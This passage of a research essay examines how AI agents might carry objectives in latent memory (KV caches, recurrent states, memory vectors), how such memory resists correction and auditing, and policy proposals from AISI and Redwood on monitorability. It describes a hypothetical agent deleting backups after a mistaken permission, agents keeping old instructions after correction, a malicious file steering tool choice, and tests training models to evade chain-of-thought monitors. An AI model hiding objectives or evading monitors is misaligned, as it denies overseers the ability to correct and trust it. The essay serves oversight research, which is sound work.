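After step 3, the trace in the first layer is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Subtracting it from 2.5 gives the correct value, 1.5. But the second layer still holds 31.25 instead of 3.25. The excess of 28 built up over all three steps, and because of the squaring, it depends on how the permission combined with the other tokens. To calculate it, the engineer would need the first layer's values without the permission at every step, which means running the layer again.

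A real network has many such layers, and the permission may also have changed what the agent wrote. Those words became new inputs, so subtracting the original message's contribution would leave their contributions in place.

### Edited text with a reused cache

The same problem arises in a transformer if someone edits Monday's message but reuses the KV cache for later text, because those entries may still carry traces of the permission. The serving system in *Capture the lifecycle* avoids this by treating everything after a changed message as expired. Recomputing all of it is slow when the edit comes early in a long context, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

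Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, shows that updating only the cached entries for a changed fact can fail to correct a model's decision. A model had to decide whether to cancel an order, under a rule that allowed cancellation only if the order was pending. Changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision. Updating only the cached entries for the status left the decision almost entirely the same in most models, while recomputing everything after the status changed it completely.

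In a second experiment, which is closer to withdrawing a permission, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule so that the correct decision reversed. Updating the entries for that word produced less than 1% of the full effect, while replacing the entries for the later text produced essentially all of it. The models had already computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later positions, often at punctuation and line breaks.

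Most of the cache may change little after an edit. *PatchKV* (2026) compared old cached values with freshly computed ones and found similarities of 0.68–0.75 near the edit, rising to 0.97–0.99 at the far end of the text. Recomputing only the values near the edit may not be enough, however, because in Li's experiments eight positions accounted for 74–79% of the effect on the decision. The cache can therefore be very similar on average while a few entries still carry the old conclusion.

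Two repairs that take little computation worked in Li's tests. The first adds a correction at the end of the context. A plain statement of the new value raised the probability of the right decision to about 1.0, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered this to 0.81. The second updates only the entries for the status and lets the model reason in writing, which led it to reread the status. Neither repair is sure to work for an agent with a long history, since some of Menon and colleagues' trading models kept following their transcripts after the researchers changed their instructions.

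In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that replaces the cached entries for an unwanted passage with vectors meant to cancel the passage's effect on later entries. In one test, the passage was a malicious file containing an instruction for an agent to choose the wrong tool. KVEraser worked better than deleting the passage's entries, recomputing 15% of the later text, or telling the model to ignore the passage. Full recomputation was even more accurate, but took 10.7 times as long.

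KVEraser doesn't change the later entries, so they still carry the passage's influence, and the new vectors only offset it. The offset may not work for requests unlike those in training. Someone must also find the passage first, and KVEraser's designers tested it on only one continuous passage at a time. The cloud-bill permission may have left several passages, including the line about the database servers.

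Recomputing the cache can also remove information the engineer wants the agent to keep. Zhou and colleagues gave three models histories in which some facts later changed. Compared with hiding the old records, deleting them and recomputing the cache raised accuracy on questions about the present by 4–10 percentage points, but lowered it on questions about the past by 20–41 points. After such a correction, the cloud-bill agent might not be able to tell which earlier steps relied on the permission. The engineer should therefore keep a separate copy of the original log.

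### Models with two kinds of memory

A hybrid model has a recurrent state as well as a KV cache, so correcting the text and rebuilding the cache may not be enough. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two hybrids, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave each model an instruction such as "Answer only in French", then kept either its cache or its recurrent state and discarded the other.

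With the cache alone, the models could name the requested language but used it only about 1% of the time. With the recurrent state alone, they followed the instruction with 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They could reliably look up a specific value from the context with the cache alone, but never with the recurrent state alone.

Discarding half of a model's memory puts it in an unusual condition, so the researchers also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested in the second.

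Correcting only the cache of such a model might therefore produce an agent that can quote the new instruction but follows the old one. These tests used simple instructions, such as which language to answer in. A ban on deleting particular snapshots may depend on both kinds of memory, because the recurrent state alone could not supply specific items.

### Rollback and replay

An engineer can roll back a transformer by cutting off its cache at an earlier token. *Tandem* (2026) points out that a recurrent state must be saved in advance, because the final state already mixes in later tokens. Running the update backwards is rarely practical. If each step multiplies the state by 0.99, reversing 1,000 steps would magnify any rounding error about 23,000 times.

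Saving the states takes fairly little storage. According to *Tandem*, the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B, one of the hybrids in Afendulev and colleagues' tests, takes about 50 megabytes regardless of the text's length. Saving it every 10,000 tokens over a 300,000-token job would take about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with more than 9 gigabytes for the cache. Some systems already save recurrent states to avoid repeating work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron models do this, using a method that engineers first implemented for Kimi K3.

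Rollback works best for an objective the agent acquired late. The cloud-bill permission came in Monday's first message, so rolling back to before it would almost be a full reset. Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has done. The machines it switched off on Monday would stay off, and the engineer would have to tell the agent that they were off. If the agent then reopened its old notes, it could readopt the plan to delete the snapshots.

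Replay with a changed instruction would keep more of the work. The engineer would run the model on Monday's message with the permission changed to a ban, then feed in the recorded tool results. Unlike a replay meant to reconstruct what happened, this one needn't reproduce the old state exactly, because the engineer wants a different state.

But the log also contains what the agent wrote under the old permission. If the engineer feeds those messages back in, the context still includes "delete vol-7 snapshots (approved)". If the agent writes new messages instead, it may issue commands whose results aren't in the log. As a compromise, the engineer could replay only their own messages and the tool results. The agent would then recover the inventory and the savings from these, without its old reasoning about the snapshots.

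### Checking that a correction worked

Asking the agent what its instructions are is a poor test, since Afendulev and colleagues' models could name an instruction they weren't following. A probe can also mislead, because it might still find the old permission after it had stopped affecting the agent. After further training, a small recurrent network in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) used one piece of information in its state only about 1% as much as before, although about half of that information was still decodable.

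Comparing the corrected agent with one that never had the permission is more informative. Li and colleagues count an erasure as successful if the edited model gives its likely responses roughly the same probabilities as it would if the unwanted passage had never been in its context.

For the cloud-bill agent, the engineer could build the comparison agent by replay, with the ban in place from Monday. Copies of both agents would then work in a simulated cloud account where deleting backups was an easy way to meet the target. The account should include backups that the correction didn't mention, to check that the agent applies the ban generally. Some copies should first do several hundred steps of unrelated work, because the Sokoban agent usually returned to a plan of its own once the editing stopped. The engineer should also check that the corrected agent still has the inventory and the right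 savings total.

A small test can miss rare failures. If none of 100 independent copies deletes a backup, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 copies with no deletions.

This comparison is harder to set up if the agent picked up the unwanted objective from its own earlier actions or from other agents' messages, because there may be no single sentence to leave out of the replay. The engineer could roll back to a state from before the objective appeared, but would first have to find out when that was.

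## What is gained and lost when memory becomes latent?

Latent memory is harder to read and correct than text, but developers are interested in it because vectors take up little room in the context, save computation, and can be adjusted directly in training to improve the agent's results.

### How much can one vector hold?

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most this much information:

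log<sub>2</sub> 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold far more:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

By this measure, one vector can hold at most the information in nearly 4,000 tokens, many times more than the cloud-bill agent's two summaries contain. But the ban on deleting backups affects what the agent does only if the vector encodes it and the model uses it.

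*NextMem* turns a passage of text into 15 vectors, and a decoder turns them back into text. If each vector has 4,096 16-bit numbers, together they can hold 983,040 bits, almost 250 times the maximum for a passage of 240 tokens. Even so, the decoded text was not always exact. Its word overlap with the original scored 0.98 on one set of passages and 0.86 on another, where 1 is a perfect match. Storing each number in only 4 bits hardly changed these scores, so most of the capacity was not needed.

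The language model also made poor use of the information the vectors contained. In one test, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly from the original text, 80.7% from text decoded from the vectors, and only 51.8% directly from the vectors. The vectors had been trained to reproduce text rather than to help answer questions.

### Do agents do better with latent memory?

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour et al., 2026) tests latent memory in TextWorld, a set of text games in which an agent explores up to 65 rooms to complete a goal. The system stores a vector for each of the agent's past turns. Before each new action, a trained network compares the current situation with all the stored vectors and produces eight new ones, which go in front of the prompt. The language model's weights stay fixed.

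With these vectors, the agent solved 37.5% of the held-out games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same model with its full history in context but no vectors. Averaged over all attempts, the figures were 24.2% and 18.6%. There were only 40 games, ten of them duplicates, so the larger gap is a difference of five games.

The experiment compared an agent that had the full text history and trained vectors with one that had only the text, so it did not test latent memory against text memory. Untrained vectors lowered the share of games solved to 22.5%, so the improvement came from training, and similar training might also have improved a text memory. Of the attempts without vectors, 71% ended because the history outgrew the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 58% of those with vectors. A text summary might have kept some of those attempts going.

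Fallahpour and colleagues also tested question answering, replacing the source documents with 16 vectors. Their system beat the same language model given the full documents on seven of eight benchmarks, but its memory network had trained on questions from those benchmarks and the language model had not. On a test of checking factual claims, one version scored 82.6% with real documents and about 77% with random noise in their place, so much of its accuracy there came from training rather than from the documents. Increasing the number of vectors from 16 to 128 changed the results by less than a point on four benchmarks and made them worse on two.

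*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with text. It stores each memory as text along with the hidden states that a language model computes from that text. For a new task, it retrieves several memories, and a small network decides how many vectors from each, if any, to give the agent. The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, the same set of simulated household tasks used to test MemGen.

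| Version of the 7-billion-parameter agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text memory, trained on worked examples | 38.0% |
| Text memory, trained by reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| The same, with more trainable parameters | 44.9% |
| Latent memory, without the learned conversion into the model's input format | 46.0% |
| Full latent memory | 52.9% |

All five versions drew on the same source memories and had the same number of training examples and updates. The full system's 8-point lead over the best text version is therefore decent evidence for latent memory, although the researchers did not show that the two had exactly the same number of trainable parameters. Their comparisons with existing text-memory products are less useful because the latent systems worked from skill cards that a Gemini model had written, while the text products built their memories from raw records.

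Latent memory can also save a lot of computation. With 512 documents, Fallahpour and colleagues' system answered in 0.74 seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds when the model read everything. *FlashMem* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) produces memory vectors directly from the model's existing KV cache. With a context of 64,000 tokens, it took 12.3 milliseconds per step, about a fifth of MemGen's time, and its accuracy was similar. However, the same model with no added memory took 10.0 milliseconds. Hou and colleagues did not compare FlashMem with text notes, and they tested it on maths, coding, summaries and searches of long documents, not on agents.

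None of these experiments shows that vectors are better than text at preserving an objective. In both TextWorld and ALFWorld, the agent's goal stayed in its text. The vectors helped it use past experience, for example to escape a loop between rooms it had already explored. A latent memory could help the agent use past experience and still lose a ban that the text no longer contained.

### What the engineer loses

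Suppose the cloud-bill agent's notes existed only as vectors. Several simple tasks would become difficult:

| Task | With text notes | With vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Show the record to an outside auditor | The auditor reads "Do not delete any backups" | The auditor needs a decoder and evidence that it is accurate |
| Find every mention of backups | Search for the word | Search for similar vectors and hope that none are missed |
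| Find out what changed on Tuesday | Compare the two summaries line by line and notice that the ban is gone | Compare thousands of numbers, many of which may differ for unimportant reasons |
| Give the job to a different model | Pass on the file | Train a conversion into the new model's format |
| Restore the ban | Type it in | Compute a suitable vector with the right network, then test its effect |

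Some designs keep part of these abilities. Similarity search works reasonably well in *NextMem*. In a test on long conversations, the five closest matches included a relevant passage 44% of the time, compared with 80% for a specialised text-retrieval model. A 44% hit rate may be good enough for reminding an agent of something useful, but an auditor who needs to find every permission to delete data can't rely on it.

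*NextMem*'s vectors also roughly keep the order of the original text. When the researchers changed names and other details sentence by sentence, the changes showed up mainly in the corresponding vectors. An engineer could use this to see which part of Tuesday's memory had changed, but not whether the change removed the ban or reworded it. This wouldn't help with the eight vectors in TextWorld, because the network recomputes them for every new situation, so they would change even if the agent had forgotten nothing.

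Latent memory is harder to move to another model than text because two models can use vectors of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers can mean different things in each model. Feng and colleagues trained separate versions of their system for Qwen and Llama models, and did not show that a version trained for one would work with the other. Fallahpour and colleagues' stored vectors come from a separate embedding model, so several language models could share them, but each would need its own trained network to convert them. A company that replaced its model halfway through the cloud-bill job might therefore have to rebuild the agent's memory from the original text.

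Storing one vector per turn makes some corrections easier. The engineer could remove the vector for the message that mistakenly gave permission to delete snapshots, and the network would compute the next eight vectors without it. But the engineer would need an index linking vectors to messages, and the store would still contain any later turns that the permission had influenced.

Whatever form the memory takes, the log would still contain the engineer's instructions, the results of Monday's inventory and the command that deleted the snapshots. The engineer could work out what happened and undo some of it, but could not easily tell whether the agent had lost the ban, ignored it or failed to connect it with those disks. ElasticMem also keeps the text behind each memory, and its software could log how many vectors each memory contributed. In one household task, a large share of the vectors came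 from a plan for a different task that also ended with placing an object on an open surface. Feng and colleagues caution that such patterns do not show that any one memory caused the agent's success.

People can't read stored vectors, but Fallahpour and colleagues warn that the vectors can still encode sensitive information. *NextMem*'s decoder recovers some passages almost word for word. A company could therefore have a memory that its own auditors can't check but that someone with the right decoder could read.

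### Text loses information too

Text memory can lose constraints. In the cloud-bill example, the second summary left out the ban, and the summaries of real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied omitted 19% of users' constraints. A defender of latent memory could argue that vectors might preserve more, since nobody has to decide in advance which sentences to include in a short summary.

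The evidence gives some reason to doubt this for bans. Fallahpour and colleagues found that, on questions about long stories, their vectors did better than retrieved text at answering "why" and "how" but worse at "who" and "which". They suggest that compression preserves the overall structure but loses exact words, and they list the loss of fine detail as a limitation. Whether a short instruction like "Do not delete any backups" covers vol-7 depends on an exact name. Researchers could test this by planting constraints in long transcripts, as Wang and colleagues did, and measuring whether agents follow them more often with vectors or with summaries of the same transcripts.

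Even if text and vectors lost the ban equally often, the loss would be easier to find in text.

Unlike vectors, readable notes can also make people overconfident. An engineer who reads "Finish storage clean-up" may assume that the agent still respects the ban and approve the next step. With vectors, the engineer would know that the agent's aim was unclear and might test its behaviour first. This is a good reason not to treat notes as proof of an agent's objective. But the engineer can run the same tests on an agent that keeps notes, and reading the notes can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, investigators discovered from the agents' reasoning that the agents had a false belief about how a scorer worked.

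### Can software translate the vectors into prose?

Most of these losses would matter much less if software could reliably translate vectors into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that attempts this. According to the paper, earlier interpretability tools have taught researchers a great deal, but their outputs are still complex. A natural language autoencoder produces a written explanation instead.

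*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. The activation verbalizer takes a vector h from inside the model under study and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor tries to reproduce h from that description alone. Both models first learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it processes various texts. Reinforcement learning then trains them together to make the reconstructed vector ĥ as close as possible to h.

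The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector, and the sums run over many examples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average.

The autoencoder accounted for 61% of the variation in Claude Opus 4.6's vectors. About 64% of its claims about the general theme of a text were plausible, compared with only 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. An explanation of the cloud-bill agent's state might therefore correctly mention computer storage but get the ban or the name of the disk wrong. It might also omit the ban, because a single instruction may account for very little of the variation and could fall within the 39% left unexplained.

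Training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the harbour is closed" whenever the ban is in force and "the harbour is open" when it isn't. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover the right vector every time, but the engineer would learn nothing about backups. Redwood Research had this kind of arbitrary code in mind when it defined opaque serial depth.

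Outside researchers found evidence of this problem in Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. They trained one autoencoder that started from sensible guesses and another that started from deliberately false ones. The two reconstructed vectors almost equally well, with scores of 0.70 and 0.68. Claude judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their own explanations became more informative during training. Both findings could be right, because a description can carry more information for the reconstructor while containing fewer true statements for a human reader.

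Training removes some false text. When the same outside researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting explanation, it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence was identical every time, so it didn't help distinguish the vectors. A false statement that varies with the vector can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

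Such explanations could still give an auditor useful leads. If several of them mentioned deleting backups, the engineer would have good reason to pause the agent and investigate. But an explanation saying that the ban was in force would not be enough reason to let the agent continue. To check that claim, the engineer could change "the ban is in force" to "the ban has been withdrawn", have the reconstructor turn the new description into a vector, and put it into a test copy of the agent. If the copy still protected the backups, either the words didn't have their ordinary meaning or that vector wasn't controlling the decision.

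*NextMem*'s translations are easier to check than those of a natural language autoencoder because each set of vectors comes from a known passage, which anyone can compare with the decoded text. The autoencoder is meant to describe a state that the model computed itself, so there is no original text to compare with. An auditor would face this harder problem if an agent had developed its own objective in latent memory.

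### Agents that use text and vectors together

Developers may be able to use both text and vectors. On 15.9% of the factual claims that Fallahpour and colleagues tested, only their latent memory was right, and on 10.0% only a system that retrieved text was right. They suggest that combining the two could work better than either alone. A hybrid would also keep a readable record, so it looks like a good compromise.

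However, the text in a hybrid can seem complete when it isn't. The TextWorld agent's prompt contained its whole history, yet adding eight vectors changed which games the agent solved. Similarly, the cloud-bill agent's notes on Wednesday might correctly state the target, the ban and the contents of the vol-7 snapshots, while its vectors still made deletion more likely because of a permission the engineer had since withdrawn. The full-bandwidth transformer's text is incomplete in a similar way at every step.

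How serious this gap is depends on what the vectors are computed from. In TextWorld, the network recomputes them each turn from the recorded text, so nothing accumulates in them between turns, and an engineer with all the weights could reproduce them. In FlashMem, new vectors enter the KV cache, which the system uses to produce later ones. A conclusion could therefore pass from one set of vectors to the next without appearing in the text.

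Training could also make the text less informative. If an agent can get what it needs from its vectors, rewards for completing tasks give it less reason to write the same information in its notes. None of these studies tested for this, but developers could do so by checking during training whether another model can still take over the task using only the notes.

A company could find out how much the text leaves out by running copies of its agent with and without the vectors and comparing their decisions. If the cloud-bill agent deleted the snapshots only when it had its vectors, the engineer would know that the notes did not explain the deletion. Agreement between the copies would be reassuring about the decisions tested, but disagreement could arise because an agent trained to rely on vectors works badly without them, as some Coconut models did. The company could avoid this problem by replacing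 the vectors with those of an agent that had never received the permission.

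## How close are deployed agents to latent memory?

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any widely used general-purpose agent carries latent memory from one session to the next. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that current AI systems store memories and communicate with other systems in text, and that future ones might use vectors instead. Sheffield and colleagues likewise treat stored activations as a possibility for future models. The products described earlier also use text memory. Claude Code continues from written summaries, and OpenClaw keeps instructions in files that its users can edit.

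This evidence is weaker for closed models, because a company can change how its servers store a conversation without customers noticing, especially if the stored version is encrypted.

### Encrypted memory and latent memory

OpenAI's compaction service returns such an encrypted item. When a conversation exceeds a length the developer has set, the server shortens it, and the item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into later calls. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Its coding agent, Codex, uses the service automatically when developers connect it through the gateway run by Vercel, a cloud company. *Compact context*, the documentation for the Bifrost gateway, lists xAI and Microsoft's Azure as also supporting this kind of compaction.

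Encryption controls who can open a memory. Whether anyone can understand it once it is open depends on its form.

| Memory between calls | What the customer can read | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Everything | Everything it receives |
| Encrypted text | Nothing | Everything, after decrypting it |
| Vectors | Numbers that need a decoder | The same numbers |
| Encrypted vectors | Nothing | Numbers that need a decoder, after decrypting them |

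OpenAI's servers must be able to decrypt the item, because the model uses its contents. In automatic compaction, the item also stores the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation, and the model can call them again later. A tool definition must keep its exact names and formats, so this part is probably ordinary data. OpenAI's guide sometimes calls the result a summary, and ExOpenAI, a programming library for the service, describes the field as "the encrypted content of the compaction summary". All this suggests that the item contains encrypted text, but OpenAI's description of it doesn't specify what form the "prior state and reasoning" takes, or whether OpenAI's staff can read it.

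The item's size also doesn't show whether it contains latent memory. ExOpenAI gives a limit of 10,485,760 characters, or about 7.9 megabytes if each character encodes six bits, as is common for encrypted data. At the rate given earlier for GLM-4.7, an item of that size would hold the KV cache for fewer than 25 tokens, so it is very unlikely to be a copy of a long conversation's cache. But it could hold 960 vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, and the latent memories in recent experiments used far fewer vectors than that.

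A record that customers can't read may still be plain text to the provider. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident read agents' raw chains of thought at OpenAI, while outside users often receive only summaries.

In either case, the cloud-bill engineer can't read the encrypted item. Suppose the engineer typed the ban on deleting backups into Monday's message. According to Bifrost, if the engineer calls the compaction service separately, the output includes the original user messages as well as the encrypted item, so the ban stays readable. If compaction runs automatically, OpenAI suggests that developers can drop everything before the latest item to make requests smaller and faster. Wednesday's agent would then have the ban only if the item preserved it, which the engineer couldn't check. Keeping the full log and sending the ban again with each request would be safer.

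### Recurrent layers in open models

Open models are easier to assess because anyone can examine their architecture. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, describes Kimi Delta Attention as a "fixed-size recurrent state overwritten in place". According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, an updated model released on 4 November, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones.

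A large general-purpose model therefore already carries latent state while it runs. A session that starts from text notes starts with a new state, so the old one doesn't serve as memory across sessions. Anyone with the weights and the complete log can also recompute the old state. But turning latent state into lasting memory would take fairly little engineering. Some servers already save recurrent states to avoid repeating work, and an agent's harness could load a state saved in an earlier session.

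If the engineer had corrected the notes in the meantime, the text and the loaded state would conflict. In the two small hybrid models that Afendulev and colleagues tested, the recurrent state largely controlled whether the model followed an instruction. The same test on Kimi K3 would show whether this holds in a model hundreds of times larger.

Recurrent layers are spreading quickly. In hfviewer, a catalogue of more than 2,400 open models, 29% of the models added in one quarter of 2026 had linear-attention layers, the family that includes Kimi's, up from almost none a year earlier. This figure measures releases, not usage. Efficiency seems to be the main reason. According to hfviewer, Moonshot credits a set of new mechanisms, including these layers, with making Kimi K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor.

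### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The evidence about closed models is mostly second-hand. The claim that Astra uses a looped transformer comes from a report in The Information. After the model's release, Raschka still called it a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI has commented on Astra's depth but has not published the architecture.

Even if the report is right, looping does not give a model latent memory. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, explains that a model of the reported kind passes no more hidden state from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. A new session started from text would receive no hidden state from the earlier loops.

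The post's author is more worried about what could come next. A developer can train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with more, so a company under competitive pressure could raise the number with little extra work. The author guesses that Astra uses three or four. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, ran with as many as 64. Larger looped models have used fewer, and the largest in the post's survey of research, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. An AI model wrote that survey and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so the survey is weak evidence of a trend.

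### What experts told AISI

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and academia. It examines five sources of evidence about AI systems: behaviour, chain of thought, internal activations, memory, and training that makes models more honest. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that oversight will probably get worse unless developers act.

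The report raises the concerns that agents might store memories as vectors and that developers might let a model's weights keep changing between sessions. In the second case, as with Titans, clearing an agent's notes and cache would not remove an objective that had become encoded in its weights.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become the dominant design. The report's main conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, because it also covers other problems, such as models that recognise tests and change their behaviour. The likelihood ratings are judgments by UK AISI staff and apply only to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. In a personal comment, Taylor calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible".

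If text becomes less informative, companies can't yet rely on reading activations instead. Some have started to use simple probes in products, but AISI considers more advanced methods too immature for broad safety-critical use. It recommends that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, design systems so that people can still oversee them, and invest in alternatives.

### Redwood's proposal

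Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) turns the idea of reporting into specific requests. Redwood published it on 10 September, a week after Astra's release. It asks AI companies to do the following:

1. Report regularly on how much latent reasoning or communication their architectures allow, with outside experts verifying the reports.
2. Share their evidence about monitorability, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests.
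3. Publish a policy that explains which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood wants to include prototypes so that public research can keep up with new designs, and because a company can abandon a design more easily before scaling it up.

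Redwood suggests opaque serial depth, the length of the longest unwritten chain of computation, as the main measure. It also wants companies to disclose whether agents communicate in vectors, whether shared memories consist of vectors, and whether agents receive parts of each other's KV caches. Answering these questions about deployed products would also clear up the uncertainty about encrypted compaction items.

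Some of the proposed tests measure whether a model can hide a task. Researchers would give a model an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, then instruct it to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. They would begin with a simple prompt, then try better prompts, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. In other tests, auditors would investigate models that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviour, and would have to explain what each model does wrong, from what motives, and what triggers it. These audits come closer to testing whether an objective is inspectable, because the auditors have to find an answer that the researchers already know.

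### What companies have agreed to

Redwood's requests go well beyond the industry's own position. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, recommends that developers publish monitorability tests and avoid training chains of thought to look good. It also recommends that, "all else equal", they prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, at least until interpretability methods provide similar insight. Other considerations may override this advice, according to the brief, and it does not propose outside verification. The brief doesn't mention memory, so a company could follow its advice about reasoning and still store an agent's memories as vectors.

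OpenAI said that, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its system cards would report how well models can control their chains of thought, alongside how well others can monitor them. It has also committed not to apply training pressure directly to chains of thought. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company will keep its models' reasoning interpretable. Astra's system card states that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the card doesn't explain how OpenAI would define that limit. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether a later model has crossed it.

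Reporting is less voluntary in Europe. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice has companies file their reporting on monitorability with the AI Office, which regulates such models in the EU. These filings need not be public, though, and Redwood wants scientists outside the companies to be able to use the evidence.

### Costs and objections

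Companies may object that reporting on architecture would reveal trade secrets. Redwood accepts that its proposal involves sharing some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest outweighs this. To limit what companies would have to share, the verifier wouldn't need to see the architecture and could instead interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. This protects secrets but makes the check depend on employees who know the relevant details and are willing to speak. The Frontier Model Forum's brief doesn't recommend that companies publish internal chains of thought, because outside pressure could lead companies to clean them up. This doesn't conflict with Redwood's proposal, under which outside experts would see unredacted results and could redact what they publish.

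Lost performance may be harder to resolve. *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, argues that models could be more powerful and cheaper to run if they spelled out less of their reasoning, which would give companies a commercial advantage. The measured gains from latent memory are still modest and come from small research systems. If those gains grow, a company that keeps its agents' memory in text could fall behind one that doesn't. Redwood's proposal wouldn't prevent this, because Redwood asks companies to disclose and explain their choices, not to avoid latent designs.

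*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, as writing that if the first report about Astra was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki has himself warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report from Mynet, says third-hand that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed looped designs, and that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested preventing such a race may require legislation. Voluntary restraint by a few American companies wouldn't bind Moonshot. But because Moonshot publishes its weights, outsiders can already calculate Kimi K3's depth and study its recurrent state, which they can't do with Astra.

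Depth is also a flawed measure. Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth is less reassuring than it sounds, because Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth in ordinary transformers doubles only every three to four years. Among open models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, but they don't know.

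A model's depth can also stay low while the risk grows. Redwood notes that agents could exchange a lot of unreadable information by sharing parts of their KV caches, with only a small increase in depth. A shallow model trained on a deeper one's outputs might also pick up skills such as hiding messages in its text. Redwood suggests also measuring what models can do without written reasoning and comparing this with their overall ability. This is closer to the property people care about, but a model might not try its hardest in such a test, and companies can't run the test until they have trained the model.

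None of these measures would show whether an agent was carrying an objective in vectors, because maintaining an objective takes very little computation. Redwood's question about whether agents store memories as vectors is more useful here, and a company could answer it without revealing how its model works.
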